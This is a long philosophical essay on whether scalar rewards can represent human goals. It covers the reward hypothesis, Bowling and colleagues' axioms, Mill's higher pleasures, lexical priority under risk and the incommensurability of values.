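Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem scores whole outcomes, while reinforcement learning usually gives rewards one step at a time and adds them up. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis. It claims that having any goal or purpose amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and the expected value of the sum is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

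For example, a designer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly can give it a reward of −1 for every step until it gets out. The fastest escape then has the highest total. Where zero falls matters, as it did for Bentham's totals, because if the designer added 5 to each step's reward, the robot would earn 4 for every step inside the maze and would do best by never leaving.

The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just a specific way of behaving, because one can give a reward of +1 whenever the learner does what the designer wanted and −1 otherwise, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). But to give such a reward, the designer must already know the right action in every situation.

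Abel and Ho recount a 2021 theorem, by Abel and others, that when a goal allows several acceptable behaviours, sometimes no Markov reward can express it. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. Suppose a robot must paint one of two doors red and the other blue, in either arrangement. The reward for painting a door depends only on the door and the colour. The rewards for red-blue and blue-red together equal the rewards for red-red and blue-blue together, because each pair of jobs includes each door in each colour once. The two acceptable jobs therefore cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

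### When the reward depends only on the latest step

Bowling and colleagues set out exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. One way of behaving is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the person always likes the histories it tends to produce at least as much as those the other tends to produce.

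If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility. A designer can then set the reward for each step equal to the change in utility at that step. If utility rises from 0 to 3, then to 5, and then falls to 4, the rewards are 3, 2 and −1, which add up to the final utility of 4. The reward hypothesis therefore holds without further conditions if a reward may depend on the whole history. But computing such a reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

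A Markov reward avoids this burden, but it requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. They proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the person prefers the higher average and

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here *t* is one step, made up of an observation and an action, *h* is the history that follows it, and the dot joins them in that order. The reward for the step is *r*(*t*), and *u*(*h*) is the utility the later history would have by itself, with an empty history counting as 0. The discount γ(*t*) is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight of later events once *t* has happened. If a step earns 2, the discount is 0.9 and the later history would be worth 10 by itself, the whole history is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. Applying the formula repeatedly to the remaining history turns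 the utility of the whole into a discounted sum of rewards for single steps.

Suppose a coin toss will give Maria either the concert or the swim, and she must do an hour of washing-up before one of them. Under the fifth axiom, if washing-up has a discount of 1, she must not care which of the two it comes before, even if she much prefers the concert, because her chance of washing up is the same either way. With a smaller discount, doing the washing-up first shrinks the gap in value between the concert and the swim. In general, a step multiplies the gap between any two later histories by its discount, so it can narrow or close the gap but cannot reverse it.

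The formula follows directly. Because the step multiplies the gap between *h* and an empty history by γ(*t*),

$$u(t \cdot h) - u(t) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(h) - 0\bigr)$$

and *r*(*t*) is simply another name for *u*(*t*), the utility of the step when nothing follows it.

The painted doors violate this axiom because the better colour for the second door, red or blue, is the one not used on the first. People's preferences often have the same pattern. For example, someone may prefer pasta for dinner if they had curry for lunch, but curry if they had pasta. A designer can usually fix such cases by letting the reward depend on more information, such as the colour of the first door or what the person had for lunch. InstructGPT's reward model received a complete answer together with its prompt, so it could take the earlier text into account without this axiom, though the other four still matter there.

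Even with the axiom, one number per step may not be enough. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* shows that representing preferences by a plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition, additivity, and that otherwise the learner may need a multiplier as well as a reward. Bowling and colleagues' discount is such a multiplier. They let the designer multiply the discounts into the rewards in advance, so the learner receives a single number, but that number then depends on earlier steps as well as the latest one.

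Bowling and colleagues describe their result as neither affirming nor refuting the reward hypothesis. They proved that a goal has a suitable reward exactly when it satisfies the axioms, given their interpretation of what a goal is and what it means to maximise reward. The proof does not show whether any particular person's goals satisfy the axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls the hypothesis "axiomatically settled", which is right only in the sense that we now know the conditions under which it holds.

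### Limits and penalties for risk

People often want several things at once. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. A single score can combine these aims if they trade off against each other at fixed rates, but some goals set limits that gains on other goals can't offset.

Suppose a courier firm wants as much profit as possible while keeping its average emissions at or below 10 units a day. Plan A makes a profit of 5 and emits 10, and plan B makes 8 and emits 14. The firm prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that bad weather will cancel whichever plan the firm chooses, in which case it makes no profit and emits 4. Plan A would then average a profit of 2.5 and emissions of 7, and plan B a profit of 4 and emissions of 9. Both are now within the limit, so the firm prefers B. Adding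 the same chance of bad weather to both plans reverses the firm's preference, which violates independence.

Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with such limits can fall outside their account. A defender of scalar reward can argue that the firm should care about the damage emissions do and put a price on it. But limits on averages are common in regulation, and it seems too strong to call every such goal incoherent.

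Penalties for risk raise a similar problem. In another of their examples, a learner receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5, with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. A learner that subtracts more than twice the variance from the average should therefore choose the opposite, which it can do only if it remembers the first reward. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding the first reward to the information available to the learner. Abel and Ho point to 2025 work by Ávila Pires and others that similarly keeps a running total, so that a learner can pursue goals such as holding that total within a range.

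Extra memory solves that example, but a general penalty for variance also violates independence. Suppose a gamble is worth its mean minus four times its variance. A guaranteed 2 beats a guaranteed 1. If each prize instead has a 50% chance of being replaced by 0, the gamble for 2 is worth 1 − 4 = −3 and the gamble for 1 is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the preference reverses, and no way of scoring the possible totals can reproduce both choices.

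### Whether reward is enough

Sutton's hypothesis is about how to express goals. *Reward is enough*, which he wrote with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup in 2021, also proposes an origin for intelligence. They argued that maximising reward could produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. A squirrel that tries to eat as much as possible, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rivals. The reward they had in mind was a scalar, which they held can represent weighted combinations of several objectives.

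Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that scalar reward is not enough and that learners should receive a vector, with a separate number for each objective. They pointed out that weighted sums cannot select some compromises. Suppose a person can choose a day with 10 units of achievement and no rest, a day with 10 of rest and no achievement, or a day with 4 of each. If her weights for achievement and rest add up to 1, the balanced day always scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced day, even though she may like it best.

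This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a scalar score need not be one. If each day's score is the smaller of its two amounts, the balanced day scores 4 and the others score 0. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, she can rank the three days in any order. Vamplew and colleagues also noted that no scalar can represent a ranking in which one good always takes priority over another, but that objection is about the theorem's continuity axiom.

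Their argument from changing goals is harder to answer. Suppose a self-driving car is trained on a single reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the designer has to write a new reward and train the car again. A learner that had kept the four objectives separate, and had learned good behaviour for various weightings, could switch to the new weights at once. The old reward may have represented the old ranking perfectly, but a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, so it gives little help in working out what people will prefer once they or their circumstances change.

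Vamplew and colleagues also appealed to biology, arguing that animals have several drives that operate on different time scales. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. But an agent trained on one number could form several goals of its own, and their account of evolution suggests how. They describe natural selection as optimising only reproductive fitness, yet producing animals that seek food, water and company and need not represent reproduction as a goal at all. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* similarly distinguishes a final goal that operates across generations from the goals an organism pursues in its lifetime, such as a bacterium's control of its temperature and acidity. It argues that the reward hypothesis faces separate problems at each level.

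The evolutionary comparison supports the claim that a single number can produce intelligence, but weakens the claim that the number represents what the resulting agent values. People who use contraception act on drives that evolved because they led to reproduction, while avoiding reproduction itself. A developer who wants a system to care about what its reward records therefore cannot assume that the system's goals will match that reward.

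An agent with several goals can also have a scalar utility. If it weighs those goals in a way that satisfies the four axioms, it chooses as if it were maximising one number. For such agents, both sides can accept that a scalar represents the final ranking, and the dispute is about which signal is best for training them.

### What the defence concedes

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask researchers to recognise what the reward hypothesis assumes, though they do not reject it. A goal expressed as a Markov reward must satisfy all five axioms. They question completeness in particular, giving the example of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which may have no common measure of value. They suggest that researchers also consider other ways of specifying goals, such as constraints or logical conditions.

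Psychologists, including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have found many ways in which people's choices depart from the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour it leads to, so people can have coherent goals and still choose badly. This is a fair defence of their theorem, which concerns goals, but it is less help to a developer fitting a reward model, who has only people's choices to work from. If those choices are inconsistent but the goals are coherent, the developer needs a way to infer the goals from the choices, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

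A successful fit also does not show that the axioms hold, because a Bradley–Terry model returns scores even when no scores could represent the choices, as in the earlier cycle of three answers.

Hedonism guaranteed a complete and transitive ranking because it compared all goods by their amount of pleasure. If goods differ in kind, there is no common amount to guarantee such a ranking. The defence of scalar reward then depends on whether human preferences satisfy the axioms, and it includes no general argument that they do.

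## The case that goods differ in quality

Qualitative hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only good, but that a pleasure's value depends on its kind as well as its amount. Its best-known defender is John Stuart Mill. The claim that pleasures differ in kind is much older. Aristotle supported it by observing that when people try to enjoy two activities at once, the more pleasant one drives out the other.

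### Aristotle's flute

In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that the more pleasant of two activities drives out the other. He notes that people who love the flute cannot follow a discussion if they overhear someone playing, and that people in the theatre eat the most sweets when the actors are bad.

Aristotle argues that enjoying an activity helps a person do it well. People who enjoy geometry grasp its propositions better, and they are the ones who become geometers. Pleasure from another source interferes with an activity, much as pain does. Someone who finds writing painful stops writing, and someone who enjoys the flute stops listening to a discussion when they hear one being played. He takes this as evidence that the pleasures of the flute and the discussion differ in kind.

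The interference alone doesn't show that pleasures differ in kind. A person who tries to follow two discussions at once will lose track of at least one, although both offer the same kind of pleasure. People have limited attention, and whatever they enjoy more takes more of it. Aristotle himself says that a much more pleasant activity drives out another more strongly, so the effect depends on the amount of pleasure.

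Aristotle's contrast between pleasures that help an activity and pleasures that hinder it is better evidence. Enjoying a discussion helps a person follow it, but enjoying flute music makes the discussion harder to follow. If pleasure were the same whatever its source, equal amounts should help the discussion equally. Bentham could reply that pleasure draws attention towards its source, so equal pleasures from different sources can affect the discussion differently. That seems right. Aristotle's example shows that pleasures differ in their effects, but equal amounts of them could still be equally valuable.

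The example does cause trouble for scoring each activity separately and adding the scores. Suppose an hour of discussion and an hour of flute music are each worth 5. An hour of both at once may be worth only 6, because the listener enjoys neither properly, but adding the separate scores gives 10. A single score for the whole hour avoids this problem because it can be set to 6.

Pleasures that differ in kind need not differ in value, so Aristotle adds that the pleasure of a good activity is good and the pleasure of a bad one is bad. He also ranks the pleasures of thought above those of the senses. When people disagree about what is pleasant, he takes the good person's experience as the measure. A quantitative hedonist can reject all of this, because Aristotle judges activities by something other than pleasure. Mill tried to rank pleasures by quality without giving up hedonism.

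### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill accepted that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. Critics had called this a doctrine fit for pigs. Earlier utilitarians had answered that mental pleasures last longer, are safer and cost less than bodily ones. Mill agreed, but he also thought that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable in themselves than others. He argued that people consider quality as well as quantity when they judge everything else, so it would be absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone.

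Mill's test is to ask people who have experienced both pleasures. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, then it is the more desirable. They may also prefer it even though it brings more discontent, and refuse to give it up for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of". In that case, he says, its superiority in quality so far outweighs quantity that quantity is "of small account". If the judges disagree, the majority's decision is final.

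Mill thought it unquestionable that such judges prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, including intellect, imagination and moral feeling. Few people would agree to become an animal in exchange for all the pleasures an animal can have. He attributed this preference mainly to a sense of dignity. He also distinguished happiness from contentment, which is easier to reach for someone who wants little. It is better, he wrote, to be "Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and a fool who disagrees knows only one side of the question.

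In *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, Gibbs (1986) finds a very similar argument in Plato's *Republic*. Plato divides the soul into three faculties, each with its own pleasures, and lets the wise judge between these pleasures because only the wise have experienced all three kinds. Gibbs also quotes Aristotle's remark that nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however much they enjoyed what children enjoy.

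Mill's test resembles the way developers collect data for a reward model, since in both cases people compare two options and the majority wins. But Mill disregards choices made out of weakness, as when a person chooses an indulgence despite knowing that health is worth more. Saunders notes in *J. S. Mill’s Conception of Utility* (2010) that a judge may pick poetry on some days and the children's game of push-pin on others. If every choice counted, each pleasure would be higher than the other. Mill's test therefore concerns a settled judgement, which a record of choices may not reveal.

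Mill also has to explain people who have known both pleasures and settled for the lower. He believed that they had already lost the capacity for the higher one, which he compared to a tender plant that dies if neglected. This is plausible for someone whose job left no time for music. But if preferring the lower pleasure always counts as proof of lost capacity, nothing could count against Mill's claim. Testing it would require a separate sign of capacity, such as whether the person can still follow a difficult piece of music.

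It is also unclear whether the judges prefer poetry because it is more pleasant, as Sidgwick's reduction of quality to quantity would have it, or because it is a better kind of pleasure. Mill points out that quantity has no better test, since only people who have felt two pains can say which is sharper. That is a fair reply to anyone who trusts judges about intensity but not about quality, though it gives an observer no way to tell whether quantity or quality explains a choice. Saunders suggests that people may be infallible about how intense their own pleasures are but can be wrong about their quality. A score that only records what the judges prefer doesn't have to separate quantity from quality.

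### Lexical priority or a trade-off

Many readers think Mill gave higher pleasures lexical priority, so that any amount of a higher pleasure outranks every amount of a lower one. Millgram, in *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes* (2008), compares this ranking to alphabetical order. A word beginning with *j* comes before any word beginning with *k*, and the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Similarly, lower pleasures would matter only when options offer equal amounts of the higher. Millgram argues that Mill needed this ranking because he held that liberty outweighs any amount of the goods people could gain by giving it up.

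Saunders reads Mill as allowing quality and quantity to trade off. He imagines someone who values only wine, and values it for itself rather than for the pleasure of drinking it. This person always wants more of the same wine, but may prefer a glass of fine wine to a bottle of poor wine. They would probably not choose a thimbleful of the fine wine over a bottle of one only slightly worse. Someone can therefore value only wine and still care about its quality as well as its amount, and Saunders thinks the same can be true of pleasure.

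The philosopher F. H. Bradley objected that Mill gives no way to compare a little of a higher pleasure with a lot of a lower one. To work out the sum, Bradley wrote, "You must go to quantity or nothing." Saunders accepts that such comparisons may need an exchange rate but denies that the rate must come from quantity. Mill's answer is that competent judges supply the rate.

Sidgwick would still object that if dignity makes one pleasure better than another, dignity is a good in its own right. Saunders replies that "quality" is shorthand for whatever features make us prefer one pleasure to another. A person might value dignity only in pleasures, as the wine lover values flavour only in wine. Whether she is a hedonist depends mostly on the definition of the word. A single number can represent her ranking under any definition.

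Mill's text seems to favour the trade-off reading. He says what follows *if* judges would refuse any quantity of the other pleasure, not that they always would. He also calls the judges' preference the rule for measuring quality against quantity, and such a rule would be of little use under a strict lexical order. Saunders adds that Mill doesn't divide pleasures into just two classes, so chess may be higher than draughts, and draughts higher than push-pin. If every step up had lexical priority, people would have to give up even poetry wherever it left less time for philosophy, which conflicts with Mill's enthusiasm for varied ways of living. The trade-off reading can also accommodate Millgram's point, because liberty may be one of the few goods that judges would not exchange for anything.

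The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines an angel who offers you either the life of the composer Haydn, who lived for 77 years, or the life of an oyster with very mild pleasures, which can last as long as you like. If Haydn enjoys 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster enjoys 1, the oyster's total overtakes Haydn's after 77,000 years. Saunders argues that the higher quality of Haydn's pleasures makes it reasonable to choose his life. But if each unit of Haydn's pleasure is worth 100 times as much, the oyster still overtakes him after 7.7 million years. A simple trade-off between quality and quantity therefore can't justify preferring Haydn however long the oyster lives. One must also think that the oyster's later years add less and less, or that no number of them could ever be enough.

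### Chocolate, sex and opera

In *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, Saunders discusses two philosophers who think people's actual preferences refute Mill. Kristin Schaupp argues that most people would not give up chocolate for any amount of reading, and Michael Hauskeller argues that they would not give up sex for any amount of opera. If reading and opera had lexical priority over chocolate and sex, anyone who had tried both should be willing to make the trade.

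On the trade-off reading, Mill doesn't have to predict that people would give up chocolate for poetry. After several hours of poetry, another hour may give so little pleasure that chocolate cake is the better choice, even if its pleasure is of a lower kind. Saunders also questions whether the example is a fair test, since someone who refuses to give up chocolate permanently may just want variety. A fair test would compare an amount of one pleasure with an amount of the other, without asking anyone to live with only one.

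That reply also weakens Mill's evidence. A person who became a pig would lose reading, conversation and music all at once, so her refusal to become one may also reflect a love of variety. Saunders grants that Mill perhaps should not have moved from comparing two pleasures to comparing two ways of living.

Saunders also denies that sex is always a lower pleasure. Sex that expresses intimacy in a long relationship may use higher faculties that a one-night stand does not, just as one person may study a wine's flavours while another enjoys only the bubbles. The point is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a pleasure's rank depends on how each person enjoys it, the judges have to compare particular experiences, and a general verdict on sex and opera means little. Saunders writes that, whatever we choose, "our choice can always be accommodated by Mill's theory", which means the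 theory can't help us choose until the judges have given their verdict.

Davies, in *Rethinking ‘Higher’ and ‘Lower’ Pleasures*, suggests that people would refuse to give up their *capacity* for mental pleasure, even though they happily give up particular instances of it. Someone may turn down an evening with friends to watch television, but no amount of television would persuade her to lose the ability to enjoy friendship. Davies thinks bodily pleasure is similar, since he would not become a robot without bodily pleasures, however rich its mental life. He concedes that such refusals may only show that people cannot imagine very large amounts.

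A single number can represent this pattern. Suppose *m* units of mental pleasure score *m*/(1+*m*), *b* units of bodily pleasure score *b*/(1+*b*), and the total is their sum. Each score rises with the amount of pleasure but never reaches 1. A person with 2 units of each has a total of 1.33. If her mental pleasure falls to 1 unit, raising her bodily pleasure to 5 units would restore the total. If her mental pleasure falls to 0, no amount of bodily pleasure would restore it, because bodily pleasure alone scores less than 1. The same is true if the two pleasures are swapped.

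### Trumping and discontinuity

In *Well-Being* (1986), the philosopher James Griffin distinguished two ways in which one good can outrank another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* summarizes. One good *trumps* another if any amount of the first, however small, is more valuable than any amount of the second. There is a *discontinuity* between them if enough of the first is more valuable than any amount of the second, though a little of the first may not be.

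W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, seems to have believed in trumping when he wrote that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. Griffin thought discontinuity more plausible in many cases. Fifty years of life with close relationships, understanding and beauty might outrank any number of years barely worth living, although five minutes of the richer life might not.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) call trumping "strong superiority" and discontinuity "weak superiority" in *Value Superiority*. Both violate what they call the Archimedean property of value, which requires that for any amount of one good, some amount of the other is at least as good. Holidays usually have this property. Someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen would probably change her mind if the Copenhagen trip were long enough.

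Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that a good of finite value can outrank every amount of another good if values do not add up at a constant rate. Suppose *a* hours of poetry are worth *a*, and *n* hours of push-pin are worth *n*/(1+*n*). One hour of push-pin is worth 0.5 and nine hours are worth 0.9, but no number of hours is worth 1. An hour of poetry therefore outranks any amount of push-pin, while half an hour of poetry is worth the same as one hour of push-pin. This is a discontinuity even though every value is finite. The score *a* + *n*/(1+*n*) represents both goods in one number.

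Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also raise a difficulty for superiority. A long series of pastimes could run from poetry to push-pin, with each only slightly worse than the one before. If poetry is superior to push-pin, then the series must include a pastime such that enough of it outranks any amount of the next, slightly worse one. One can take this as a reason to reject superiority, or conclude that superiority need not involve a radical difference in value.

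Limits on total value make the second conclusion easier to accept. Suppose the value of one pastime levels off at 10 and the value of its neighbour at 9.9. Enough of the first outranks any amount of the second, but their limits are only 0.1 apart. The philosopher Simon Knutsson is willing to call the first pastime "lexically better", though he recognises that others may not be. This superiority is much weaker than the one Ross claimed for virtue over pleasure.

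### Which rankings fit in one number

A scalar can easily represent a trade-off between quality and quantity. If quality is the value per millilitre, 125 ml of a wine with quality 3 scores 375, and 250 ml of a wine with quality 1 scores 250. A scalar can also represent discontinuity, as the poetry score does, but it cannot represent trumping if both goods can come in any amount.

To see why, write (*a*, *b*) for *a* hours of poetry and *b* hours of push-pin, where each can be any number from 0 upwards. Suppose more poetry is always better, and push-pin matters only when the amounts of poetry are equal. Now suppose some function *s* gives each pair a real number, with higher numbers for better pairs. For every amount of poetry *a*, an hour of push-pin is better than none, so

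$$s(a,0) < s(a,1)$$

There is therefore an interval of numbers between these two scores. If *a*′ is any larger amount of poetry, then (*a*′, 0) is better than (*a*, 1), which gives

$$s(a,0) < s(a,1) < s(a',0) < s(a',1)$$

The intervals for *a* and *a*′ do not overlap. Every interval contains a rational number, which is a fraction of two whole numbers, so we can choose one from each and give every amount of poetry its own rational number. An endless list can contain all the rational numbers, but Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain all the real numbers. There are therefore too few rational numbers for every amount of poetry to have its own, so the function *s* cannot exist.

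The economist Gérard Debreu published this argument in 1954. It involves no gambles, so it rules out representing the ranking even on an ordinal scale of real numbers. Larger scores for poetry wouldn't help, because the problem is the number of separate intervals the ranking requires, not their size.

The obstacle disappears if the higher good comes in discrete amounts. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz cite a standard theorem that real numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking whose levels can be listed. Computers can store only finitely many different amounts, so Debreu's proof does not necessarily rule out programming such a ranking.

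For example, suppose Maria gives an evening grade 1 if she sees a friend and grade 0 if she doesn't, and company has lexical priority over chocolate. An evening of grade *g* with *n* chocolates can have the score

$$g + \frac{n}{1+n}$$

Nine chocolates without company score 0.9, and 99 score 0.99. Company without chocolate scores 1, and company with nine chocolates scores 1.9. No number of chocolates adds a full point, so the score would still work with more grades. It ranks every evening correctly as long as Maria knows what each evening will contain.

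### Where the score fails

A score used in reinforcement learning also has to rank choices correctly when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Maria can have nine chocolates for certain, or a chance *p* of seeing her friend and otherwise nothing. The chocolates score 0.9. The gamble scores *p* on average, since seeing her friend scores 1 and getting nothing scores 0. A system that maximised the average score would choose the chocolates whenever *p* was below 90%.

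If company has strict priority under risk as well, Maria should compare her chances of company first, so she should prefer the gamble for every *p* above zero. No real-valued score can represent that preference. If company scored 1,000 instead of 1, the chocolates would have the higher expected score only when *p* was below 0.09%, but any finite score for company leaves some *p* above zero at which they do. Her preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, because no chance of company is exactly as good as the nine chocolates.

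Giving company infinite value doesn't solve the problem. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith describes a doctor choosing between three drugs that would each cure a patient. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20% for one, 1% for another and one in 100 million for the last. The doctor should obviously use the last drug. But if death counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it makes the average outcome infinitely bad, so all three drugs get the same score.

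### Whether risk discredits lexical priority

One could reply that Maria's preference is mistaken. Giving up nine chocolates for a one-in-a-million chance of seeing a friend is hardly sensible, so perhaps a scalar reward should rule it out. Huemer (2010) generalizes this objection in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. The claim that one good outranks any amount of another concerns choices whose results are certain, and he argues that every way of extending it to uncertain choices creates problems.

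He considers someone who has money to give to charity and thinks a great work of art is worth more than any amount of poverty relief. If any chance of a masterpiece takes priority, the poor would get nothing, because almost anyone might produce one with enough training and there would always be another student to support. If the priority applies only when a masterpiece is certain, it never applies, because nobody can guarantee one. The score *g* + *n*/(1+*n*) leads to a similar result, since a 99% chance of company scores 0.99 and 100 chocolates for certain score slightly more.

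The remaining possibility is that the donor ignores any chance of a masterpiece below a threshold, say 10%. Suppose she has $20,000, and two artists each need $10,000 to have an 8% chance of producing one. If she considers each gift separately, both fall below the threshold, so she should give the money to the poor. But if the artists' chances are independent, supporting both gives a 15.4% chance of at least one masterpiece, so she should support both. The threshold therefore implies both that each gift is a mistake, whatever she does with the other $10,000, and that making the two gifts together is right.

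Chad Lee-Stronach replies in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. According to Smith, Lee-Stronach does this partly by letting people ignore risks that are small enough. Smith thinks this could make the theory unstable if "small" means improbable, so he proposes to judge which risks are negligible by how abnormal an outcome would be, instead of by its probability alone. He argues only that a theory can model lexical priority, not that anything has it.

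Someone who wants to keep a scalar could make company outrank chocolate, except when the chance of company is tiny, by giving company 1,000 points and capping the total from chocolate at 1. A 1% chance of company then scores 10, more than any number of chocolates, while a 0.05% chance scores 0.5, the same as one chocolate. The donor also avoids her contradiction if she ranks complete plans for her money by their average score. This ranking is consistent, so she can't favor making both gifts while rejecting each one whatever happens to the other.

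The drawback is that extra chocolates soon count for almost nothing. That may be reasonable for one person's chocolates, but Smith objects to using the same method for headaches suffered by different people. The millionth person's headache would count for much less than the first person's, although it hurts just as much. Even in choices that involve only chocolate, the limit means Maria would have to prefer 99 chocolates for certain to a 98% chance of any number, however large.

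Huemer's argument is persuasive against giving strict priority to any chance of a higher good, however small. Most actions slightly change the chance of some higher good, so lower goods would hardly ever affect a decision. People who say that no number of headaches is as bad as a death still drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, even though driving carries a small risk of killing someone. This behaviour fits a very large but finite difference in value better than strict priority, although it also fits a habit of ignoring tiny risks. The argument does not affect the trade-off that Saunders finds in Mill, and it does not rule out discontinuities in value when outcomes are certain.

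### Vectors and infinitesimals

Anyone who still wants strict priority under risk can replace the single number with a vector. Maria's vector could give the average amount of company first and the average amount of chocolate second. The gamble is (*p*, 0) and the chocolates are (0, 9). She compares the first numbers and looks at the second numbers only if the first are equal, so she prefers the gamble whenever *p* is above zero. This also solves the doctor's problem, because the drugs now differ in their average number of deaths.

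These preferences are complete and transitive. They also satisfy independence, because adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles shrinks the difference between their vectors but does not reverse it. They violate only continuity among von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses such utilities to formalise the idea that avoiding a severe environmental harm, such as catastrophic climate change, should come before ordinary costs and benefits.

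One can also write the same ranking as a single quantity, by using numbers that are not real numbers. Let ε be an *infinitesimal*, a number greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. An evening of grade *g* with *n* chocolates then has the value

$$g + \varepsilon n$$

The gamble is worth *p* and nine chocolates are worth 9ε, which is smaller than *p* however small *p* is. Mathematicians call such number systems *non-Archimedean*, because adding ε to itself any finite number of times never reaches 1, whereas adding a positive real number to itself enough times always does. Utilities with infinitesimals can therefore represent strict priority in one quantity, but that quantity is not a scalar reward, which has to be a real number.

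A learner that used vectors would have to estimate them from experience, and its estimates for two options would almost never have exactly equal first numbers, so the second number would have almost no influence. A designer could treat small differences in the first number as ties, but this can make the preferences inconsistent. Suppose the learner ignores differences in company below 0.1 and compares the vectors (0, 2), (0.08, 1) and (0.16, 0). It prefers (0, 2) to (0.08, 1) and (0.08, 1) to (0.16, 0), because it treats company as equal within each pair and the first option has more chocolate. But it prefers (0.16, 0) to (0, 2), because a difference of 0.16 is too large to ignore, so its preferences form a cycle.

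## The case that some values cannot be ranked

Someone who gives company strict priority over chocolate can still rank any two evenings. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that some pairs of options cannot be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and they do not seem equally good.

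Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, uses the word for values that no common unit can measure. Chang's sense is weaker, because people can rank options without a common unit, as Maria did with the hospital visit and the concert.

### The small-improvement argument

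Let A be the legal career, B the musical career, and A+ the same legal career with a slightly higher salary. The argument that the careers are incommensurable has three premises:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. But A+ is better than A and not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.

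No scalar reward can satisfy all three premises. Under premise 1, neither career can score higher than the other, so both must have the same score, say 50. Under premise 2, A+ must score more than 50, even if only 50.001, so it scores higher than B, which contradicts premise 3. The proof uses only the order of the numbers, so changing the scale would not help. It also needs only three options, whereas strict priority rules out an ordinal score only when the higher good comes in too many different amounts.

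Premise 2 is hard to deny if only the salary changes. Premises 1 and 3 depend on people's judgements about a difficult choice, and most of the dispute is about whether to trust those judgements. R. Duncan Luce published an older version of the argument, about preferences, in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. That version seems safer, because a person can be more certain that a small pay rise would not settle her choice than that neither career is better. It is also more relevant to reward models, which developers fit to preferences.

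Chang stresses that options are comparable or incomparable only with respect to a particular consideration. Two careers may be comparable in financial security but not in well-being. People asked to judge answers only by truthfulness may therefore face fewer hard choices than people asked to pick the better answer.

### Incomparability, parity and rough equality

Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable, meaning that no ranking of them is true. His conclusion assumes that one option can only be better than, worse than or exactly as good as another. Chang proposed a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they worked in such different fields that it seems wrong to call them equal.

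To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are still comparable, Chang imagines a row of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small difference in a single respect cannot make comparable artists incomparable. If so, the next sculptor up the row is also comparable with Mozart, and so is each one before that, back to Michelangelo.

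This chaining argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough of them does. Small differences between sculptors may likewise add up to a change in how they compare with Mozart. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, also points out that people who accept only the three usual relations (better, worse and equally good) will stop at the first sculptor Mozart is no longer better than.

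Chang compares parity to distance. London and Glasgow are 345 miles apart, and that difference favours neither city. Carlson objects that distance belongs to a pair of places, while each option has its own degree of goodness. He instead defines parity by which options are better than which others. On his definition, A can be on a par with B, and B with A+, even though A+ is better than A. Equal scores cannot represent parity, because if A and A+ each had the same score as B, they would have the same score as each other.

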